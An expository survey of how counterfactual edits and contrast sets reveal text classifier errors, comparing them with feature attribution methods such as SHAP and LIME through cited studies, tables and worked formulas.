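A language model's edit may flip a classifier's prediction because the model has identified what the classifier relies on, or because the edit changes the text's sentiment and the classifier happens to be accurate. To tell these apart, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on IMDB with the labels reversed, so that it labelled good reviews negative and bad reviews positive. Its accuracy on the normal test set was 17%. To change its prediction from "positive" to "negative", an editor has to make a bad review good. They prompted the language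 models to adapt to the reversed labels.

Given a list of important words, Llama-3.1 flipped 28% of this classifier's predictions and GPT-4o-mini flipped 38%, while both flipped well over 90% of the accurate classifier's. With validation, the rates were 76% and 79%. The models mostly wrote text that fit the ordinary meaning of the labels, and validation recovered many flips by selecting the attempts that happened to work on the classifier. A high flip rate on an accurate classifier is therefore poor evidence that the edits reflect how that classifier works. GPT-4o-mini did best, which suggests that models better at following instructions would narrow the gap between the two classifiers.

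Editors that aim to flip the prediction can hide classifier errors, because they treat edits that do not flip it as failed attempts. For instance, the classifier that Wu and colleagues describe still predicts positive for "It is scary for kids". MiCE would respond by masking more words, a validation step would discard the sentence, and iFlip would revise it, perhaps until it became "It is a terrible film for kids". The user would then see a fluent counterfactual with a flipped prediction and would not learn from it that the classifier got "scary" wrong.

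This could discard many candidates. Llama-3.1 without guidance flipped 45% of SNLI predictions, so roughly half of the ten candidates collected for each pair during validation will fail to flip the prediction. Some fail because the edit was poor, as in the laundromat example, where the classifier was right to keep its prediction. Others may be sound edits that changed the correct label, in which case the unchanged prediction is a classifier error.

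Polyjuice returns both edits that flip the prediction and edits that should flip it but don't, which is why Wu and colleagues used it to find errors. Its weakness is the opposite of MiCE's. Because it has no information about the classifier, it will seldom produce the small, unexpected change that flips a prediction when it shouldn't, which a gradient-based search is good at finding. A user of validation or iFlip could get some of both kinds of edit by saving the rejected candidates and having someone label them.

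## What classifier errors do edited inputs reveal?

An edited input reveals a classifier error when the edit changes either the prediction or the correct label but not both. Running the classifier shows whether the prediction changed, but someone must read both texts to tell whether the correct label did.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier that labelled the original text correctly can fail on an edited version by ignoring a change that matters or by reacting to one that does not. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call these errors "under-sensitivity" and "over-sensitivity". A classifier that labels "I love this movie" positive is under-sensitive if it also labels "I hate this movie" positive, and over-sensitive if it labels "I love this film" negative.

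These sentences follow an example from *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022), which describes a tool for checking classifiers before deployment. The tool searches for edits that flip the prediction. Because a flip is correct for "hate" but wrong for "film", a user then rates, from 1 to 5, how well each new prediction matches what they expected. The risk score is the average of 5 minus the rating, so a flip caused by "hate" adds little or nothing, while one caused by "film" can add as much as 4. Like other methods that look only for flips, the tool cannot find under-sensitivity.

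A user can sometimes detect an error by knowing only whether an edit changed the correct label. If the correct label stays the same but the prediction changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. The same is true if the correct label changes but the prediction doesn't. The wrong prediction may be the one for the original text, so the user needs the correct label to identify it. The user also needs the label to detect an error in three-class tasks when the correct label and the prediction both change, but to different classes. For example, an edit to an NLI pair may change the correct label from entailment to neutral while the prediction moves from entailment to contradiction.

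### Edits that should change the prediction

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. For SNLI, three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The project cost about $10,800.

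They then trained classifiers on ordinary data and compared their accuracy on original and edited texts:

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1,700 reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM (an older neural network) | 1,700 reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 reviews | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 reviews | 93.2% | 88.3% |
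| BERT | 500,000 SNLI pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% (edited premise), 74.3% (edited hypothesis) |

The support vector machine did no better than guessing on the edited reviews. It had learned to treat words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative, and the workers had no reason to change those words when they reversed a review's opinion.

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. It classified 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, but only 15.4% of those with an edited premise. Each hypothesis appeared with two new premises, one for each of the two labels the original pair did not have. The classifier's prediction stayed the same because the hypothesis did. A prediction that was right for the original pair was therefore wrong for both edits, and one that was wrong for the original was right for exactly one edit. This gives an expected accuracy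 of (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5%, close to the measured 15.4%. BERT's 54.3% is well above this, which suggests that it used the premise in some cases and relied on the hypothesis in others.

Some of the drop may have come from the style of the edits. A BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edited reviews differed somewhat from the training data in ways unrelated to sentiment.

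Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned such edits into a general testing method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They were concerned that a test set usually shares the quirks of the training set. In SNLI, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in either the training or the test data. A model can gain accuracy by treating "cat" as evidence against entailment, and collecting more data in the same way would not expose this. A small edit changes the label but keeps most of the quirks.

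Formally, a contrast set $C(x)$ is a sample of texts $x'$ that lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, each with its correct label. In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on expert judgement instead of a distance formula. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, edited test examples by hand. For example, they changed the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", so that an argument against the original claim became an argument for the new one. They made the edits without consulting a model's predictions, to avoid targeting that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes.

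Their main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right. For $N$ sets,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in \{x_i\} \cup C(x_i)\bigr],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct label and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. These are the results for the five on which they measured plain accuracy:

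| Dataset and task | Edits per original | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 1.0 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 1.0 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES (which of two events came first?) | 1.7 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
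| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two images?) | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Consistency is hard to compare between rows because a set with more edits gives the model more chances to fail. IMDB has two classes and one edit per review, and its figures imply that BERT gave both versions the same label in about 22% of pairs and almost never got both wrong. Nearly all of its errors on these pairs were therefore failures to change a prediction.

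To check whether the edited texts were simply harder or badly labelled, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering questions they had written. Their accuracy on IMDB was 94.3% for the original texts and 93.9% for the edited ones. Their largest drop on any of the four datasets was 6.8 points, on a reading-comprehension dataset where the model's accuracy fell by 15.1 points.

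Contrast sets can also reveal errors that a standard test is unlikely to catch. One experiment used a parser, a program that identifies a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but its consistency on such pairs was 17.3%. It usually attached the phrase to the same word in both versions.

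Gardner and colleagues point out that a good score on a contrast set proves much less than a bad one. Each failure shows that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place near that example, but a model with a good score may still fail on edits that the set doesn't include.

Writing the edits by hand is also slow, taking one person about a week for 1,000. Wu and colleagues later used Polyjuice to generate edits for training and evaluating classifiers on three tasks, and report that this took around 70% less annotation effort than writing them manually.

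### From single edits to patterns

A single error may be a fluke, so an analyst can make the same kind of edit to many texts and count the errors to see whether they are systematic. Gardner and colleagues recommend sorting edits by kind from the start. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage, their model scored 67.5 out of 100 when the edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Wu and colleagues report that generated edits can also support this kind of analysis and reveal behaviour that human experts easily miss.

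In NLI datasets, hypotheses that contain negation words such as "not" are disproportionately contradictions, so a classifier may learn to predict contradiction whenever such a word appears. An analyst can test for this by negating many hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled neutral and grouping the edits into templates.

A template describes an edit in general terms. For example, changing "A woman" to "No woman" and changing "The dog" to "No dog" both replace a determiner (a word such as "a", "the" or "her") with "no". Software labels each word with its part of speech, writes both edits as "determiner → no", and looks for templates that cover many of the observed edits. The analyst can then calculate a flip rate for each template.

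If "determiner → no" often changes the prediction from neutral to contradiction, many of those flips are probably errors. A hypothesis is neutral when the premise neither entails nor contradicts it, so its exact negation is also neutral. For example, if the premise is "A woman is standing at a bus stop", then "A woman is waiting for her sister" and "No woman is waiting for her sister" are both neutral, because either could be true.

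Some flips would still be correct, because replacing a determiner can do more than negate the sentence. If the premise says that a girl is walking a dog, "The girl is walking her dog" is neutral, since the dog may belong to someone else. "The girl is walking no dog" contradicts the premise. Someone therefore has to label a sample of the edits to turn a template's flip rate into an error rate.

Joshi and He measured more directly how often classifiers mistake negation for contradiction. They tested classifiers on MNLI, another NLI dataset, using only pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise. A classifier they trained on ordinary SNLI pairs got 63.3% of these right, while one trained on the same amount of data from Kaushik and colleagues, including the edited examples, got 55.7%.

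Changing a number tests for the opposite error. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise mentions a lady's two children eating a pizza. Replacing "two" with "three" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction, so a classifier that still predicts entailment is under-sensitive.

### Edits that should leave the prediction alone

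Over-sensitivity matters most when the edited words refer to a group of people. A test for unfair treatment replaces or removes a reference to a religion, gender or other protected characteristic in a text whose correct label does not depend on it. If the prediction changes, the classifier is wrong on one of the two versions.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) applied this test to Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. They took 200 online comments that referred to Islam and that at most 10% of human raters had considered toxic, and removed the reference in four ways. The first method deleted words on a list, and the second replaced them with Christian equivalents. The third used Polyjuice, and the fourth gave LaMDA, a Google language model, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims".

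Three of the researchers rated the results. A usable edit had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, keep its correct label, and stay reasonably close in meaning to the original.

| Method | Usable edits | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Substituting listed words | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 10.5% | Too few to measure |
| LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |

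Toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell on average with all three methods that Fryer and colleagues could measure, so Perspective API had scored these harmless comments higher when they mentioned Islam. Substitution produced the most usable edits but the smallest change in score, perhaps because the edited comments were still about religion. If the classifier scores every mention of religion as somewhat toxic, swapping one religion for another will not reveal it.

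Word lists also miss indirect references. In one comment about Muslim women, LaMDA changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" as well as "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". Substitution can also leave the topic unchanged. For example, "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind, because people rarely write "cisgender" in any other context.

A change in the score doesn't always change the outcome for a user. A site that removes comments above some threshold would treat two versions of a comment differently only if their scores fell on opposite sides of it. Fryer and colleagues still looked at all changes, since a large change below the threshold can be a sign of classifier errors on other comments.

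Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran a more tightly controlled test on four current language models that they had instructed to identify hate speech. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite. Each exists in seven versions, which differ only in naming women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. For each group $g$, they calculated the excess error

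$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Bigl(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Bigr),$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$. Because the wording is otherwise identical, a group's excess error cannot come from its having been given harder sentences.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful text and on harmless text) above 95% on the whole suite. But changing only the named group reversed the decision on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher.

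Hy4 missed the statement "I really can't stand women like you." The models often explained such decisions by calling the statement a personal dislike, but they described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. This inconsistency is an error even if the sentence is personal and not hateful, because the models would then be wrong about the other versions.

Comparing sentences from identical templates also largely removed an apparent bias, in which the models flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. The difference came from sentences with reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group now use for themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

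### Current language models

The accuracy figures for contrast sets come from classifiers that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. On simple sentiment edits, current language models have closed much of the gap. When Wang and Song tested the same four models on the review pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, balanced accuracy over originals and edits together ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%. However, these pairs have been public since 2019, so the newer models may have seen some in training.

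Wang and Song also found that consistency, the share of pairs in which a model classifies both reviews correctly, added little information beyond accuracy. If errors on originals and edits are independent, consistency equals the product of the two accuracies, and the observed share was within 0.8 percentage points of that product. For DeepSeek Flash, whose balanced accuracy was 93.7%, this implies that it got both reviews right in roughly 88% of pairs. An older result on different edits fits the same pattern. BERT's consistency on the expert edits that Gardner and colleagues wrote for IMDB was 77.8%, close to the 79% product of its accuracies on originals and edits (0.938 × 0.842). Consistency is more informative when accuracy is lower or each original has several edits.

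Negation remains difficult. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logic questions, each with several formulations. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. GPT-5.4's rate was 50% with nested negation. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference. These rates are not directly comparable with the drops in accuracy on contrast sets, because they do not distinguish errors on the reformulation from errors on the original question.

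Earlier studies found similar results. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews work on negation, including a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were more likely to ignore negation, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. It also describes a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and always when it contained a compound one.

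Models are also still over-sensitive to small edits. *perturber* (2026) describes software that makes small edits a user might make by accident, such as confusing two similar words. On multiple-choice science questions, confusing words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its overall accuracy nearly unchanged, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Comparing only total accuracy before and after an edit would have hidden most of these changes.

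None of these studies repeats Gardner and colleagues' ten comparisons, so they don't show how far the gap has closed on the harder tasks. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that current models do well on edits that reverse a film review's opinion but still make errors on negation and small changes of wording.

### When a change in prediction counts as an error

All of these tests depend on knowing whether an edit changed the correct label, and edits often fail to do what their author intended. For *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a way to find shortcuts in classifiers, a reviewer checked 100 machine-written edits that were supposed to keep the correct label the same. The label stayed the same in 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 NLI pairs. Most of the other five pairs had become neutral. If a classifier changed its prediction on 15% of such NLI edits, up to two thirds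 of those changes could be correct because the edit had changed the label.

Even simple rules produce faulty edits. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) built 126,756 pairs by adding negation to questions, and 17% failed checks for grammar, ambiguity or the scope of the negation.

Language models can do some of the checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two as judges on 529 edited reviews, including 89 that human labellers had marked as failed edits. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. But they rejected half of the edits that the human labels supported. A test built from the accepted edits could be too easy if the judges tended to reject the difficult cases.

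Language models can also write the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to make 3,000 label-changing edits to SNLI pairs and checked 10% of them by hand. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues had advised against automating this step, because a program that can edit a text so that its correct label changes must usually be able to do the task already. Current models often can do the task, but the editor and the classifier may still get the same sentences wrong. The edit's label would then be wrong, and the classifier would appear to be right.

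Even with correct labels, we can identify the cause of an error only if the edit changed one thing. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that no text edit does this perfectly. Changing a patient's gender in a medical question also changes the pronouns, word frequencies and token sequence, and any of these may affect the model's output. We therefore need a control, an edit of about the same size that leaves the characteristic of interest unchanged.

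Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias. The researchers also added controls to an earlier study of how language models respond to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed an effect larger than the control's.

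A paraphrase should not change the answer to a medical question, so the flips in the paraphrase control are errors too. They reflect general instability rather than sensitivity to gender, so training the model to ignore gender would probably not fix them.

Some biases remain even with controls. Using the same method, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias in a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. They also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, not just its answers, because a flip rate does not count a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 that leaves the answer unchanged.

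A test must also cover many kinds of edit, because it finds errors only for the kinds it contains. People who edit the same text often change different parts of it. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which positions they had changed. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed 25.5% on average, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. One set of edits is therefore a small sample of those that would have reversed the label.

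The sample also covers types of edit unevenly. Joshi and He sorted the NLI edits from that dataset by type and found 2,760 that replaced a short phrase, but only 344 that changed a quantity and 200 that changed a negation. A model's accuracy on one type is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A model they trained on insertions classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly but only 55.0% of negations, compared with 69.3% of negations for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data.

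The crowd workers' edits are also unlikely to expose a classifier that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction. Hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly contradictions in SNLI, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased this imbalance, so such a classifier would get most of the negated edits right. A test that catches this error needs negated hypotheses that are still neutral, which people seldom write when asked to change the label.

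## Why can a feature attribution miss an error that an edit reveals?

Most attribution methods for text run the classifier on versions of the input with words missing, whereas an edit puts different words in. If the classifier gives reasonable outputs for texts with gaps but bad ones for texts with new words, the attribution scores show no problem and only the edit reveals the error. An attribution also compresses many outputs into one number per word, which loses information even when the tested inputs include ones that trigger the error.

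### Removing a word and replacing it

Consider again the two questions about helping a friend with depression, which a classifier labels as duplicates. Suppose that changing "friend" in one of them gives these probabilities of "duplicate" (the numbers are invented):

| Word in that position | Probability of "duplicate" |
|---|---|
| friend | 0.98 |
| (blank) | 0.95 |
| woman | 0.20 |

Masking gives "friend" a score of 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, so the word looks almost irrelevant. Replacing it with "woman" lowers the probability by 0.78 and flips the prediction. The two results are compatible because masking only measures the effect of removing the word, not of putting another in its place. Wu and colleagues found a similar real case. Someone who sees a score of 0.03 has little reason to try the edit and find out whether the flip is an error.

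More computation would not solve this problem. Leave-one-out masking, LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP calculate their scores entirely from the classifier's outputs on masked versions of the text. If the text has $n$ words, there are $2^n$ such versions, and none contains "woman". Two classifiers that agree on all of them get identical scores, even if only one handles "woman" correctly. Integrated gradients has a similar limitation because it follows a line from an empty baseline to the original text, and that line does not include the text with "woman".

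One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words and average the results. The score of word $i$ is then

$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \leftarrow w}),$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow w}$ is the text with word $w$ in position $i$, and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to $w$ in that context. This avoids blanks, but a rare replacement hardly affects the average. If "woman" has a probability of 4% and every other likely word leaves the output at 0.97, the average is about 0.94 and "friend" scores only 0.04.

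*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with this remedy. The language model BERT guesses a masked word correctly about half of the time, so the original text makes up about half of the average. This roughly halves the score, and the score shrinks further for words that are easier to guess, however much the classifier depends on them.

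The same contrast arises when an analyst studies a concept, such as the gender or race of the person a text describes, rather than a single word. Some methods erase the concept from the classifier's internal representation of the text and measure the change in output. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) replaces the concept instead. The method splits the representation into a large part from which a linear model cannot predict the concept and a small part from which it can. It keeps the large part and sets the small part to the value expected for, say, a text about a different group. Erasure gives one average effect for the whole concept, which can be close to zero if the classifier favours one group and penalises another. Replacement gives a separate effect for each group.

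Masking also cannot show the effect of adding a word, because an absent word has no score. For example, the scores for "It is great for kids" don't measure what adding "not" would do. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a related asymmetry inside a language model. They used pairs of texts that differed only in an inserted or deleted expression of sentiment, and checked whether attribution scores picked out the internal features that the change affected. The AUROC, which is the probability that an affected feature ranks above an unaffected one (0.5 for random guessing), was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. The test scored internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than words, so it is only indirect evidence about the scores that most users see.

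With a generative model, the analyst must also decide which words can receive a score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word is eligible, integrated gradients assigns most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", the words the model just wrote. If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes mainly to "black". On 120 factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. The same problem arises when a language model writes out its reasoning before naming a class. An input word may score low because the reasoning comes between it and the label, even if changing that word would change both the reasoning and the label.

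### Averaging over many contexts

LIME and SHAP average a word's effect over many partial versions of a text, so they can hide an effect that depends on one particular context. In the Shapley formula for a text of $n$ words, the context with all the other words present has a weight of $1/n$. Suppose that deleting one word from a 20-word review lowers the probability by 0.6, but only when the other 19 words are all present. Leave-one-out masking gives the word a score of 0.6, but its Shapley value is 0.6 / 20 = 0.03. An edit changes the complete text, which is the context that has little weight in the average.

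A feature's effects in different contexts can also cancel out. Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −2 if $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, so changing $x_2$ has no effect. The Shapley values are nevertheless 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 when $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 when $x_2$ is known to be 1, so its average contribution is zero.

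*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a relevant feature can have a SHAP score of zero and that an irrelevant one can have a nonzero score. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples that include models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, so abrupt jumps are not the only cause of these mistakes. The models in these proofs are constructed, however, and the proofs do not show how often a trained text classifier behaves this way.

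### One score per word

A list of $n$ scores cannot describe how a classifier responds to all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ words. Two classifiers can therefore have the same scores and respond differently to the same edit. In the following invented example, "great" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive prediction, while "not" and "bad" work only as a pair:

| Words present | "great, wonderful" | "not bad" |
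|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four words have a Shapley value of 0.25. Removing "not" flips the prediction, but removing "great" does not. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which removal will flip it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The difference between these two phrases is one of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the prediction while the other features vary. In the table, "great" is sufficient but not necessary, and "not" is necessary but not sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues define both as probabilities. For feature $j$ with original value $a$ and original prediction $y^*$, they are

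$$\alpha_j = \Pr\bigl(\hat{y} \neq y^* \mid x_j \text{ changes, the rest stays}\bigr), \qquad \beta_j = \Pr\bigl(\hat{y} = y^* \mid x_j = a, \text{ the rest varies}\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the necessity and $\beta_j$ the sufficiency. Both depend on which alternative values count as possible.

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$, where both features lie between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 0.55. Either feature alone can flip the prediction, since it is enough to lower $x_1$ below about 0.89 or $x_2$ below 0.5. The first two rows of this table follow from the rule if all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the rest are the scores that Mothilal and colleagues report:

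| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, relative to the median input | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, relative to the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of Wachter-style counterfactuals that change the feature | 1.0 | 0.975 |

LIME scores $x_1$ about five times as high as $x_2$, but the counterfactual methods score them almost equally. One of these methods, DiCE, generates several diverse counterfactuals for the same input.

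The rule also shows what SHAP measures here. The model predicts 1 for only about 3% of all inputs. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of a feature's necessity and the amount by which its sufficiency exceeds this base rate:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.50 - 0.03) + 0.89\bigr] = 0.68, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.11 - 0.03) + 0.50\bigr] = 0.29.$$

These values are close to the reported 0.69 and 0.28. Mothilal and colleagues associate LIME and SHAP with sufficiency and counterfactuals with necessity, but here SHAP mixes the two equally. A score of 0.29 could come from many combinations of necessity and sufficiency, but someone deciding what to edit needs to know the necessity.

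$x_2$ scores zero because of the choice of reference input. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ at its median of 0.5, the sum is exactly 0.5, so $x_1$ alone seems to be enough for the prediction and gets all the credit. If the reference value for $x_2$ were 0.49, the sum would be 0.499 and each feature would score 0.5.

The scores from counterfactuals are also flawed. Changing one feature is always enough to alter the prediction here, but the reported shares imply that at least 94% of the counterfactuals changed both. Counting how often a feature changes therefore exaggerates the role of $x_2$ by including unnecessary changes.

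### Tests on trained models

Mothilal and colleagues then tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They trained neural networks on three income and credit datasets and used 200 test inputs from each. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual generator change only one highly ranked feature and counted how often it could change the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they froze that feature and checked how much the generator's success rate fell.

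On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the top three each had a necessity of at most 50%, and often below 30%. Changing the other 17 together could almost always flip the prediction. Sufficiency was close to zero on two datasets, because the generator found counterfactuals just as easily with a top feature frozen. The exception was a dataset of loans in which one feature, the lender's grade, already summarised the applicant's credit risk. LIME's top feature was nearly always this grade, and changing that top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even so, its sufficiency stayed below 20% when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

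The low necessity figures are less damaging than they look. Comparing one feature with 17 others favours the larger group, and higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, as they should be. Mothilal and colleagues also calculated SHAP relative to the median input, which gave $x_2$ a score of zero in their own example, and they acknowledge that this choice may have weakened SHAP.

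Disagreement grew with the number of features. On a fourth dataset, which had 222 features for predicting whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the severity level a nurse assigned on arrival. A text classifier with a vocabulary of thousands of words has even more possible features, but these datasets contain no text.

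Balkır and colleagues measured how necessary and how sufficient individual words are for a classifier's prediction. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is harmless. For each hateful sentence, they masked random sets of words and filled the gaps with a language model they had trained on inoffensive text. A word's necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes when it is among the words replaced, and its sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only other words are replaced.

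They applied this to six BERT classifiers they had trained on three datasets to detect either hate speech or abuse in general. The table gives the average scores for the word that names the target group in hateful statements about Muslims. The last column comes from a separate test with neutral and positive statements about Muslims.

| Training data and label | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless statements flagged |
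|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

SHAP scores the word almost equally for the two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data (0.39 and 0.37), but the first flags 78% of harmless statements and the second 22%. The word's SHAP score also ranges from 0.39 to 0.89 across three classifiers that all have an error rate of 78%. Sufficiency separates the classifier with the low error rate from the other five. LIME gives the word a score of about zero for the Davidson hate classifier, so it misses that classifier's bias.

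However, sufficiency has an advantage in this comparison. Keeping "Muslims" and refilling the rest of the sentence with inoffensive text often produces a harmless statement about Muslims, and the separate test consists of such statements. The result therefore supports running the classifier on the kind of text where one suspects an error more than it supports sufficiency as a general measure of importance. The generated sentences were also of mixed quality, and they got worse as the number of replacements rose.

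### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on what anyone can infer from attribution scores. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the model's scores are the sums of theirs. The result also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which, roughly, a model's behaviour near one input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

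Suppose that someone knows a feature's score and wants to infer how the model responds when that feature changes. For example, they may want to know whether a small increase in the feature raises the output. Any rule for answering from the scores has a sensitivity, the probability of a yes when the true answer is yes, and a specificity, the probability of a no when the true answer is no. In the worst case over the models in the class,

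$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

A person who ignores the scores and guesses yes with probability $q$ does equally well, with a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1 - q$.

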